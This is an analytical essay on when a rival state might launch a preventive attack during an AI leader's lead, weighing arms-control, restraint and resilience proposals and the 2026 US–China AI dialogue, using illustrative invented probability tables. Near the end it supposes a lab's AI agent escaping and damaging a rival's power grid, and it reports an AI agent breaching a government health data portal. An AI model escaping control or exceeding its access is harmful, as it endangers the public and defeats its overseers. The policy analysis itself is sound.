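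The danger of war could also be low throughout, but still be highest during the gap. Patell and Guest note that estimates of the risk vary dramatically, with Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) at the high end and Burdette and Demelash at the low end.

### Before the lead exists

The best reason to attack early is that the attack might still prevent the lead. Before month 0 of the invented timeline, the leader has no finished model to copy and hide. Past attacks on nuclear programmes also worked best when they came early.

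*The Manhattan Trap*, by Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman, works out what follows if superintelligence would bring a decisive military advantage. Katzke and Futerman don't claim that it would. They borrow the assumption from people who want the United States to race for superintelligence. If the first superintelligence makes its owner unbeatable, a rival that wants to survive has to stop the project before it is finished. If the rival could still deter the owner afterwards, the advantage would not be decisive, and the main reason to race would disappear.

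On these assumptions, a state can race without a serious risk of great-power war only if at least one of three things is true:

- its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean;
- it can keep the project secret;
- its rivals think they can win the race themselves.

Katzke and Futerman think secrecy is probably impossible at the scale required. But the other two conditions may partly hold in 2026. It isn't clear that Chinese leaders expect the first superintelligence to rule the world, and Chinese models trail American ones by months rather than years. If so, the argument implies that an attack is unlikely for now. The risk would rise if Beijing came to believe both that the first superintelligence would be decisive and that China had fallen too far behind to build it first.

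Katzke and Futerman describe the race as a *trust dilemma*, in which each state would rather hold back and races only because it expects the other to race. This differs from a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state would race even if it knew that the other would not. If the race is a trust dilemma, much of the danger before month 0 would come from mistaken beliefs about the other side's plans.

The main objection to the idea that the risk of attack peaks early is that the rival has the least evidence of a threat when an attack would work best. Rendall and colleagues find it hard to imagine China or the United States going to war with a nuclear power over "ostensibly harmless activity". From the outside, a data centre training a decisive model looks much like one training a shopping assistant. The rival could also attack later if the leader's new weapons took years to arrive.

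### During the gap

The rival has both the evidence to justify an attack and the means to carry it out only during the gap. It lacks the evidence before month 0 and the means after month 48.

Rendall and colleagues come fairly close to this view, since they think an evident intelligence explosion on the other side would make war more likely. They cite the Cuban missile crisis as a case where a government risked nuclear war rather than let its rival gain a decisive advantage.

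That crisis was also about a military build-up. Soviet crews were still preparing the missiles in October 1962 when an American aircraft photographed them, and some of President Kennedy's advisers wanted to bomb the sites before the missiles were ready. Kennedy chose a naval blockade. The Soviet Union withdrew the missiles, partly in return for a secret American promise to remove similar ones from Turkey. The approaching deadline led Kennedy to accept a terrible risk, but he still had time to bargain with the missiles only days or weeks from completion. A gap of several years would leave much more time to bargain.

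The argument that attack is most likely during the gap depends heavily on who the rival is. An attack during the gap can only delay the build-out, so a rival that is a few months behind would do better to catch up. The IAPS review states the premise that China would expect to lose nearly all its power, but only for the case where no other country has AI of similar quality. A rival seven months behind would lack similar AI only briefly, while one that has almost no AI industry or has lost its supply of chips might lack it permanently.

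### Why war may be unlikely throughout

Burdette and Demelash, two researchers at RAND, do not try to predict whether anyone will build AGI. They ask what it would do to international politics if progress continued. Jack Clark, in *Import AI 430*, an issue of his AI newsletter, quotes the four variables that they think determine the pressure to attack:

1. *The expected shift in power.* A large and sudden change is more dangerous than a small and gradual one, especially if the side that gets AGI first is likely to stay ahead.
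2. *How well prevention would work.* The options differ in how much they would delay or stop the other side.
3. *What prevention would cost.* The costs include any war that follows.
4. *Whether conflict seems inevitable.* A government may expect a war with its rival in any case, or expect the rival to make excessive demands once it is stronger.

Burdette and Demelash apply these variables to three scenarios in which pressure to act leads to the use of force, and conclude that the absolute probability of war is low.

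A government would choose war only if it believed that AGI would shift power decisively and irreversibly, that its enemy intended to destroy it, that force could prevent this, and that the fighting wouldn't grow into a general war that destroyed it anyway. If there is a 50% chance that a government holds each belief, given that it holds the earlier ones, the chance that it holds all four is one in sixteen.

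Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, adds that the risk falls if AI spreads slowly through economies and armed forces, because governments will feel that they have time to catch up. Slow adoption lengthens the gap, so a longer gap can be less dangerous, but only if the rival can use the time. In the bargaining model, a rival that expects the same sudden loss at the end of a longer gap still attacks, but later.

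Theft is another reason to expect peace, because a government that can steal the leader's model has less need to attack. *Against racing to AGI* cites a framework with five levels of cybersecurity for AI developers, in which only the highest level can stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. No developer can currently prevent such a theft, according to the paper, so a very large lead is unlikely if the thief has the skill to use and improve what it steals. The paper nonetheless predicts that states in an AGI race will consider sabotage and missile strikes.

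The low estimate could also become outdated, because it depends partly on leaders' doubts about AGI, which could fade as AI improves. Clark points out that experts who convince a government of AI's power may also make that government more willing to attack.

### When the leader is the attacker

Burdette and Demelash also find that the leader is more likely to attack a rival that is about to catch up, to preserve its monopoly on AGI, than a rival is to attack the leader to prevent a monopoly.

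There are good reasons to expect the leader to attack during the gap. It knows from use what the technology can do, while the rival has to infer this from outside. The leader may also have stronger forces, and it would have fewer targets to destroy if the rival's AI industry is smaller. The best counterexample is the United States, which let its atomic monopoly lapse without a war.

Burdette and Demelash's first version, a working paper, discusses "preventive war" throughout its abstract. The abstract of the later RAND version, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, still calls the probability of war low, but it says that preventive *attacks* are more likely to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. Its three scenarios are now about "preventive military action" rather than wars. The conclusion is otherwise the same, but the new wording also covers a raid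 on a few data centres after which the victim chooses not to retaliate. Such raids could be considerably more likely than war, so the low estimate for war is not an estimate for all uses of force.

A leader that wants to preserve its monopoly also has to attack before its rival catches up. If the rival is seven months behind, the leader has to attack by month 7 with the forces it already had, because its first new weapons don't arrive until month 24. If the rival is 36 months behind, the leader can wait for those weapons and attack at any time in the following year. The current short lag between American and Chinese models therefore makes this kind of war less likely too, unless a software-only route gives the leader a usable advantage within weeks.

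### Is ambiguity or racing the greater risk?

Two chapters in the collection by Kreps and colleagues disagree about what makes the approach to AGI dangerous. The political scientist Sarah Kreps blames ambiguity. In what she calls the "pre-AGI zone", governments can't tell what their rivals' AI can do or what their rivals intend, so they assume the worst. A government may then strike early rather than face a stronger enemy later. Kreps assumes full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so this period could be long. She favors moving through it quickly while letting governments see some of each other's progress, such as test results and the computing each developer uses.

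Kreps also expects AGI itself to reduce the danger, because it could forecast how each side would react in a crisis. She imagines governments and companies running separate simulations to a common standard, so they could compare results without revealing their secrets.

Miles Brundage, who used to work on policy at OpenAI, blames the race. He predicts that by the end of 2027 computers will do almost every economically valuable computer task better and more cheaply than people. He observes that companies now arrange days or weeks of outside testing for a new model, whereas two years earlier they sometimes held a model back for many months. Governments had years to work out the rules of nuclear deterrence, but AI could transform the strategic situation in weeks or months. This could lead to a preventive war, which he calls preemptive, or to a *flash war*, in which automated systems on both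 sides escalate faster than people can stop them.

Kreps's main historical example doesn't support her argument very well. She attributes the crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962 to uncertainty, but most of them happened after both superpowers had the bomb, so its arrival had not made their intentions clear. The arrival of AGI would probably resolve even less uncertainty, because during the gap the rival would know that the leader had AGI but not which weapons would follow, or when. The two sides would also find it hard to agree on shared forecasts while one could forecast much better than the other.

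Brundage's evidence is about companies cutting corners on safety, which is quite different from governments starting wars. The flash war he describes could start without either side fearing decline. It requires automated weapons in service, so the risk would grow from month 24 onwards and might be greatest after the gap had closed.

The volume's editors suggest that the disagreement depends on whether competition makes openness less likely. It probably does, because a leader that fears theft or attack has good reason to hide its best model and methods. Kreps's proposal needs both speed and openness, and if racing discourages openness, it would produce the ambiguity that she fears. In another chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that stability depends on what leaders believe about AGI, even if those beliefs are wrong. A rival that wrongly expected to lose its nuclear deterrent could attack in any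 phase.

### Multiplying three chances

The arguments so far suggest a simple comparison of the phases, based on the chance that the rival meets each of three conditions for attacking. It must be convinced that the lead threatens it, think that an attack would work, and prefer attacking to waiting. The first chance reflects Burdette and Demelash's expected shift in power, and the second reflects the effectiveness of prevention. The third combines the costs of an attack with how inevitable a conflict seems.

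Every phase in the table lasts 24 months, so that none looks more dangerous just because it is longer. All the numbers are invented. They represent a case in which a leader with little protection carries out a visible build-out that ends in a sudden shift in power, and its rival can't catch up.

| Phase | Convinced | Thinks attack would work | Prefers attack | Chance of attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
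| 24 months before the lead | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 1.0% |
| Months 0 to 24 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 6.4% |
| Months 24 to 48 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 3.6% |
| Months 48 to 72 | 1.0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.5% |

An attack is most likely in the first half of the gap, although the rival is not especially likely to be convinced of the lead then, and an attack is not especially likely to work. An attack would work better before month 0, but the rival probably isn't convinced yet. By month 48, the rival is certain of the lead but can do almost nothing about it.

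The total chance over the eight years is about 11 percent. If the leader has nuclear weapons and this makes the rival a tenth as likely to prefer attack in every phase, the total falls to about 1 percent, but the peak stays in the same phase. Burdette and Demelash could therefore be right that war is unlikely, even if the gap is the most dangerous time.

Changing the build-out moves the peak:

| Build-out | 24 months before | Months 0 to 24 | Months 24 to 48 | Months 48 to 72 |
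|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible, sudden, poorly defended | 1.0% | **6.4%** | 3.6% | 0.5% |
| Hidden | 0.5% | 1.6% | **3.2%** | 0.5% |
| Gradual | 0.5% | **1.6%** | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| Well defended from month 0 | **3.0%** | 1.6% | 0.9% | 0.1% |

If the leader hides its build-out, the chance that the rival is convinced is only 0.2 in the first 24 months, and 0.8 once weapons appear. The peak danger then moves to months 24 to 48, when an attack is less likely to work. But secrecy also makes the rival suspicious. If rumours raise the chance in the first 24 months from 0.2 to 0.5, the danger in that period rises to 4 percent and the peak moves back there.

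A gradual build-out has no steep drop for the rival to fear, so the chance that the rival prefers to attack falls to 0.05 in every phase. The leader also stays vulnerable for longer, so the risk in the last phase rises to 1 percent. The total risk is much lower, and the peak almost disappears. This assumes that the leader concedes enough early on to make waiting worthwhile for the rival, as it had to in the bargaining model.

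If strong defences will let the leader scatter and protect its systems from month 0, the rival's last good chance to attack comes before then. In this row the rival is three times as likely to prefer attack in the 24 months before the lead, and the danger peaks in that period. If the same defences are in place two years earlier, the rival no longer has a last chance to take, and an attack would probably fail. With a 0.1 chance that the rival thinks an attack would work and a 0.1 chance that it prefers one, the danger before the lead is only 0.2 percent. The resilience that Frelinger and Mueller recommend therefore helps most if it comes well before the lead.

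These tables leave out attacks by the leader. If the rival is three years behind, the leader's risk of attacking can be estimated from the same three chances: that it is convinced the rival will catch up, that it thinks an attack would work, and that it prefers to attack. Chances of 0.5, 0.2 and 0.1 give a 1 percent risk in months 0 to 24. Once the leader has new weapons, the chances might be 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2, which give a 5 percent risk. Adding these figures to the first table gives roughly 7.4 percent for months 0 to 24 and 8.6 percent for months 24 to 48. The risk now peaks in the second half of the gap, when the leader is the more likely attacker.

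Multiplying the chances gives the right answer only if each one is estimated on the assumption that the earlier conditions hold. Multiplying averages instead can make the danger look much smaller than it is, because governments that want to attack tend to persuade themselves that the attack will succeed. Suppose half of all governments in the rival's position are hawkish, with a 0.8 chance of thinking an attack would work and, if they do, a 0.8 chance of preferring it. For the other half, both chances are zero. Each chance averages 0.4 across all the governments, and multiplying those averages gives 16 percent. The true figure is half of 0.64, or 32 percent.

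### What faster AI would change

Faster AI could shorten the gap, leaving fewer months in which to attack. The 6.4 percent risk in months 0 to 24 averages a little under 0.3 percent a month. If that phase lasted only six months at the same monthly risk, the total would be about 1.6 percent. The shorter gap would be more dangerous only if the monthly risk more than quadrupled.

A shorter gap might make an attack more likely, because the same shift in power would happen faster. In the bargaining model, a given loss of power caused an attack only when it came quickly enough. Brundage would presumably add that governments make worse decisions in a hurry. The exercises that Predd and colleagues ran give this some support, since participants' advice depended on how much time they thought the government had.

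A rival also needs time to recognise the lead and prepare an attack. Suppose recognition takes six months and preparation takes three more. If the gap before the first weapons is 24 months, the rival has 15 months left to strike. If the gap is 12 months, it has three, and if the gap is nine months, it has none. Halving the gap therefore removes four-fifths of the usable time. But a rival that expects such a short gap can't wait for proof, so it has to decide before month 0, on much weaker evidence. Very fast AI would then move the danger to the period that worries Katzke and Futerman.

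A long gap gives both governments time to bargain, and the rival time to copy the leader's AI or make its own nuclear forces harder to find. It also leaves more time for a crisis to start over something else, as one did in 1914. If the chance of a serious crisis over Taiwan is 10 percent a year, the chance of at least one is 19 percent in a two-year gap and 65 percent in a ten-year gap. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make such a crisis more likely to end in war. A long gap with a gradual shift in power might still be safer than a short one, but a rival that saw no way to catch up would have an additional reason to fight in each crisis.

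## What could make the gap less dangerous?

A rival has less reason to attack during the gap if it fears the leader less, if the shift in power is smaller or slower, or if attacking would gain it little compared with peace. The main proposals differ in which of these they change:

| Proposal | What it changes | Who must act | What the rival can check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restraint | The rival's fear | The leader's government and AI companies | Laws and penalties, but not intentions |
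| Limits on build-out | The size and speed of the shift | The leader, and preferably the rival too | Factories, satellites and large sensor networks |
| A balance of AI capabilities | The size of the shift | Both governments and their AI companies | Numbers of chips, but hardly the software |
| Resilience | The payoff from attack | The leader alone | Some of the dispersal and defences |
| Benefit sharing | The payoff from peace | The leader's government and AI companies | Whether the benefits arrive |

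The United States and China have so far agreed on a dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which are more modest steps than any of these.

### Promising restraint

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince other countries that it would not use a decisive strategic advantage to threaten their survival. They call this *restraint*, and they think it could serve American interests, since a war with a country of similar strength would do the United States severe harm even if it won.

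A private assurance does little, because a government that planned to dominate the world would give the same one. A promise is more believable if making or breaking it costs something. Patell and Guest consider four kinds of *costly signal*:

- *Tying hands.* The leader pays later, and only if it breaks its promise. With a public pledge, for example, the price of breaking it is a damaged reputation.
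- *Sunk costs.* The leader pays now, whatever it does later, as a state does when it mobilises troops.
- *Installment costs.* The leader pays later, whatever it does, as with the upkeep of a foreign base.
- *Reducible costs.* The leader pays now and gets some of it back if it keeps its promise, as with a deposit.

Sunk and installment costs do little to reassure a rival that the leader won't try to dominate it. Suppose the leader would lose 5 in a preventive war. A leader with no wish to dominate would give up as much as 5 to avoid the war. A leader that expected to gain 20 from domination would give up as much as 25, because avoiding the war would also give it the chance to dominate. Either leader would give up 4, so the rival learns nothing about the leader's intentions from seeing it do so.

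Tying hands and reducible costs are more likely to work because they penalize the leader for breaking its promise. If domination is worth 20 to the leader but it would lose 25 by breaking its promise, even an aggressive leader keeps its word, so the rival doesn't need to know whether the leader is aggressive.

It is hard to find a penalty that will still hurt once the leader has become far more powerful, a difficulty Patell and Guest call the *power shift problem*. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it. Other governments usually punish a state by refusing to trust it next time, but a state that dominated them all might not care. Patell and Guest think reputation would still matter, since a country might prefer prosperity and admiration to ruling as a tyrant, but probably not enough to solve the problem.

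The leader's intentions may also change, which they call the *type shift problem*. An election can bring in a more aggressive government, or power can make the current one more aggressive. In their model, the rival attacks if the chance of such a change is greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being dominated. If the rival would lose 2 from war and 10 from domination, the threshold is 20 percent. Suppose each American presidential election has a 10 percent chance of producing a government that would use the advantage. The chance is 19 percent over two elections, so the rival waits, but 27 percent over three, so it attacks. But a rival that expects to catch up in AI within seven months needs the promise to last only until then.

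Patell and Guest suggest several measures that the United States could start on soon. Developers could write respect for other countries' sovereignty into *model specifications*, the documents that describe how a model should behave. For weapons derived from AI, the Pentagon could stop using its most restrictive reporting rules, under which only a few members of Congress and their staff learn about a secret programme. Congress could also require the president to consult it before a first strike, though it would have to word the law carefully. A 2014 bill, which did not pass, defined a significant armed conflict as combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week. An AI-run strike might not meet that definition, because it could be over in an hour and involve no soldiers.

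Such measures could backfire. If the Pentagon announced new rules for AI-derived weapons, a rival might conclude that the Pentagon was about to have some. Patell and Guest think the benefits probably outweigh this risk, because new rules are only weak evidence of a decisive advantage.

### Removing the option to dominate

The leader could go further and make domination impossible, which Patell and Guest call a *foreclosure guarantee*. For example, the leader could build AI systems that couldn't design new superweapons, or that would refuse to. A rival that was sure of this would have nothing to fear from the leader's AI.

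But developers can't yet make models refuse reliably. The rival would also have to rule out secret systems, perhaps by tracking much of the computing in the United States. Even a model that followed the rules might contribute to ordinary research that someone else turned into a weapon, or help build a successor without the same limits.

Some of the more speculative ideas rely on hardware. In an *escrow* arrangement, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a country that it didn't control and use them remotely. If the United States broke its promise, the host could destroy the chips. The deposit would have to grow with the American economy, because $1 trillion is about 3 percent of a $30 trillion economy but only 0.3 percent of one ten times larger. The United States might take the chips back by force, though it would have to move against both its victim and the host at the same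 time. The rival might also find the chips easier to attack abroad than in the United States.

*Active shields*, an idea from the engineer Eric Drexler, are weapons that can fire only after an enemy attacks. The leader might cheat by feeding the weapon false signs of an attack, and the rival might disable it by hiding real ones. A missile that shuts itself down in the rival's airspace would be simpler and harder to fool, because it only has to detect its own location. The leader would have to convert most of its arsenal to reassure the rival, because otherwise it could attack with the rest.

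Patell and Guest also discuss automatic punishment. Under the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, United Nations sanctions would return after a complaint unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. Similarly, a leader's military data centres could lose power automatically if sensors detected that the leader had launched a first strike. But a rival that could fake the signal could switch off the data centres whenever it liked.

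Patell and Guest conclude that restraint is hard to make credible if the rival is certain that the United States will gain a decisive advantage and would use it against other countries. Making restraint credible in that case would take a great deal of policy work and perhaps technical breakthroughs, but much less may be enough if the rival is unsure.

Suppose again that the rival attacks if it sees more than a 20 percent chance of domination. It assigns a 65 percent chance to each of three steps: that a decisive advantage is possible, that the United States would then obtain one, and that the United States would use it to dominate. Multiplying these gives a 27 percent chance of domination, so the rival attacks. If modest reassurance lowers the last estimate to 45 percent, the total falls to 19 percent and the rival waits. A rival that was certain of the first two steps would wait only if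 it put the last at 20 percent or lower.

This is a good reason to start early, while the rival still has doubts, but a weaker reason to rely on restraint during an evident intelligence explosion, when those doubts might disappear within weeks.

### Limiting what the leader builds

A leader that can't prove its intentions could still limit what it builds. Against a nuclear-armed rival, the most useful limits would cover the few projects that threaten the rival's deterrent, such as interceptors in orbit and networks of ocean sensors. The leader could then build drones and factories without making the rival fear for its survival.

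The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 is a precedent. It originally let the United States and the Soviet Union each defend two sites with up to 100 interceptors at each, far too few to stop the other's missiles. Each side could use its own satellites to check the other's compliance. The treaty lasted thirty years, but its end illustrates the type shift problem. A new American administration gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and withdrew the following June.

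A treaty would have to limit production capacity as well as finished weapons. Suppose it allows the leader to put 1,000 interceptors a year into orbit, but the leader's factories and rockets could manage 20,000. If the leader broke the treaty, it could have 10,000 in orbit within six months. In the earlier bargaining example, the rival had no reason to attack when the shift took five periods, but attacked when it took four. If a period is a year, a treaty that slowed the shift to five years would keep the peace only if the leader couldn't suddenly speed it up. Production capacity is harder to define than finished weapons, because a factory that makes communications satellites could probably make parts for interceptors too.

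Slower building also leaves the leader exposed for longer. An agreement could reduce this exposure by allowing short-range air defences around data centres, since these can't stop intercontinental missiles. But limits on factories wouldn't affect a software-only route. A leader that stopped building but continued its research in secret might even worry the rival more.

### Keeping AI capabilities in balance

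The rival would also have less to fear if the leader never got far ahead. Hendrycks and colleagues propose threats of sabotage meant to prevent such a lead. Hendrycks and Khoja justify these threats as self-defence, arguing that seeking total dominance through superintelligence is the aggressive act. But their argument doesn't make it easier to tell when a project has gone too far.

Governments could instead maintain a balance by agreement. One proposal is to build controls into the chips so that a country could prove it was not using them for certain kinds of AI. According to Patell and Guest, the technology might take several years to develop.

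The LessWrong post *on the rationality of deterring asi* argues that powerful countries will want every state to know where its advanced chips are, so that terrorists can't get them. The United States has a similar interest in Russia keeping track of its nuclear material. Records kept for this purpose could later help verify a balance between great powers. But if the leading country showed its records to a rival, the rival would also learn where to attack.

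Equal numbers of chips would not give equal capabilities. If the efficiency of AI software doubles every year, a leader seven months ahead gets about 1.5 times as much from each chip as its rival. For the two to be level, the leader would have to use a third fewer chips or share its methods. Sharing is hard to reverse, and the rival couldn't be sure that the leader had shared its newest work.

A balance in AI alone could shift the motive for preventive attack from China to the United States. If China had AI as good as America's, China's larger industrial base might lead the United States to expect to fall behind.

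Neither government is proposing such an agreement. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* reports that Trump has made clear he does not want to share America's technological lead with China. It also quotes Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, as saying that China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up. McGuire regards that belief as an obstacle to cooperation, but it is also one of the better reasons to expect China not to attack.

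### Making an attack pointless

Frelinger and Mueller propose a strategy called AGI Rideout, which draws on the developments that stabilised the Cold War nuclear rivalry. The United States would make its AI industry resilient enough that an attack would not disrupt its progress, and would develop ways to counter an adversary's fast-changing AI weapons. It would not need to win the race or slow it down. The strategy aims to avoid disaster on the way to AGI and to keep as many options open as possible afterwards.

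The United States could do all this without a treaty or inspections. The rival would have to see enough of the preparations to know that an attack would fail, but not enough to learn how to get around them. The United States would also have to finish the work before the rival felt that it had a last chance to attack.

Resilience also takes away the rival's means of stopping the leader without making the rival trust the leader more or fear it less. But the ability to counter AI weapons would reassure whichever country was behind. If China could quickly counter new American weapons, it would lose less by coming second, so the strategy would do more for stability if both countries followed it.

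Coming second might also be less bad than governments suppose. Jackson (2026) argues in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* that a country could lose the race to advanced AI and still come out ahead in the long run if it handled the accidents and disruption better. Suppose the leader gains 100 units a year from AI but loses 60 to accidents. The rival starts two years later, also gains 100 a year, and loses only 30. Five years after the leader started, the rival has a net gain of 210 and the leader 200. This argument is reassuring only if the leader doesn't use its head start to dominate the rival.

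Mazarr combines resilience with promises in a strategy he calls "Resilient Equilibrium". The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States would show restraint in using the capabilities its AI gave it. The United States would also improve its intelligence about foreign AI and keep investing so that it did not fall decisively behind. Mazarr considers resilience the most important part. He argues that nuclear peace depended on each side's ability to retaliate, and that a standing threat to strike first would have undermined it.

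He assumes that superintelligence will arrive through many small steps and unevenly across fields, so that no single moment offers absolute dominance. In the bargaining model, too, small steps make a preventive attack less likely. If he is wrong about the pace, the promise not to attack would be hardest to keep when it mattered.

The promise also favours the leader, which mostly wants others to leave it alone. The rival gains less, because it mainly fears what the leader will do in five years. It still gains something if the leader might otherwise attack to preserve its monopoly, which Burdette and Demelash think is more likely.

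### Sharing the benefits

Making peace more attractive has the same effect as making an attack less attractive. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated programme. One of them will get AGI first, but the other also gains something once the technology spreads. The model suggests cooperation becomes more stable when the risks of acceleration outweigh the advantage of being first. Sharing the benefits of AGI would reduce that advantage.

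A simplified example with invented numbers shows how an agreement to share the gains can remove the incentive to race. Being first is worth 10 and being second is worth 2. Two countries have an even chance of being first if both make the same choice, while one that accelerates alone has an 80 percent chance. Accelerating also adds risk, which lowers a country's payoff by 2. If neither accelerates, each can expect 6. Accelerating alone raises this to 6.4, so both accelerate and each can expect only 4. If they agree beforehand that the winner will share, so that being first is worth 7 and being second 5, accelerating alone yields 4.6. That is less than the 6 each can expect if neither accelerates, so both hold back.

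The example describes the race before month 0. During the gap, sharing could work as the early concession that the leader has to make in the bargaining model. The leader might share money, medicines or access to its AI models. The rival can easily see whether these arrive, but it can't be sure they will keep coming once the leader no longer needs its goodwill.

The rival would therefore prefer benefits that the leader can't take back, such as factory designs or chips on its own soil, but these could also strengthen its armed forces. Remote access to a model is easier for the leader to withdraw, but the rival could use it to distill the model. Medicines and money are safer to share, and a rival that mainly feared for its prosperity might accept them. A rival that expected the leader to destroy it would not, because in the nuclear example the rival attacked even when the leader offered it the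 whole stake.

### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

The United States and China have started by addressing the risk of accidents. Their negotiators discussed AI during trade talks shortly before the September summit in Washington, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). At the summit, the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for AI incidents. China's foreign ministry confirmed both agreements, according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline?*, and Berkowitz reports that the White House expected the dialogue to take place by November.

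Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said the talks could cover AI agents that people can't control and the spread of cyber and biological weapons capabilities to non-state groups, according to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*. Both governments would like to prevent these dangers, whoever leads in AI. Root finds that adding such shared risks to his models could create the conditions for cooperation against proliferation.

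In November, Bessent said the dialogue had begun and the two countries were still establishing the channel, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. He expected them to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. It is unclear from his remarks whether the round due by November had taken place. The Shenzhen summit, which Bessent said produced the unwritten agreement on military AI, followed later that month.

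The White House announcement gave no starting date for the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to the Greek site InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026). Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, told VOA that a likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country. Australia has said that an OpenAI agent breached one of its government health data portals. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution gave the example of an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

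Such a channel could help prevent a preemptive attack. Suppose one of the leader's agents escapes in month 10 and damages the rival's power grid. The rival might think a war had begun, and a prompt warning could persuade it to wait. But a leader that had attacked on purpose would also call the damage an accident. To be believed, a leader whose agent had escaped might have to explain how it got out and how to stop it, and so reveal secrets about its AI. Triolo thinks whether the channel lasts will depend on how the two sides protect sensitive information.

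As these reports describe it, the agreement does not limit computing, weapons or what either country may do with a future advantage, so it does little to reduce the motive for a preventive attack. McGuire thinks the summit's limited results may be close to the most that the relationship can now support. Patell and Guest argue that regular diplomacy is still useful, partly because officials can later use it to negotiate more demanding commitments. Triolo says the channel can't work well until each government requires its own AI companies to report serious incidents and the two governments agree on which incidents to share.
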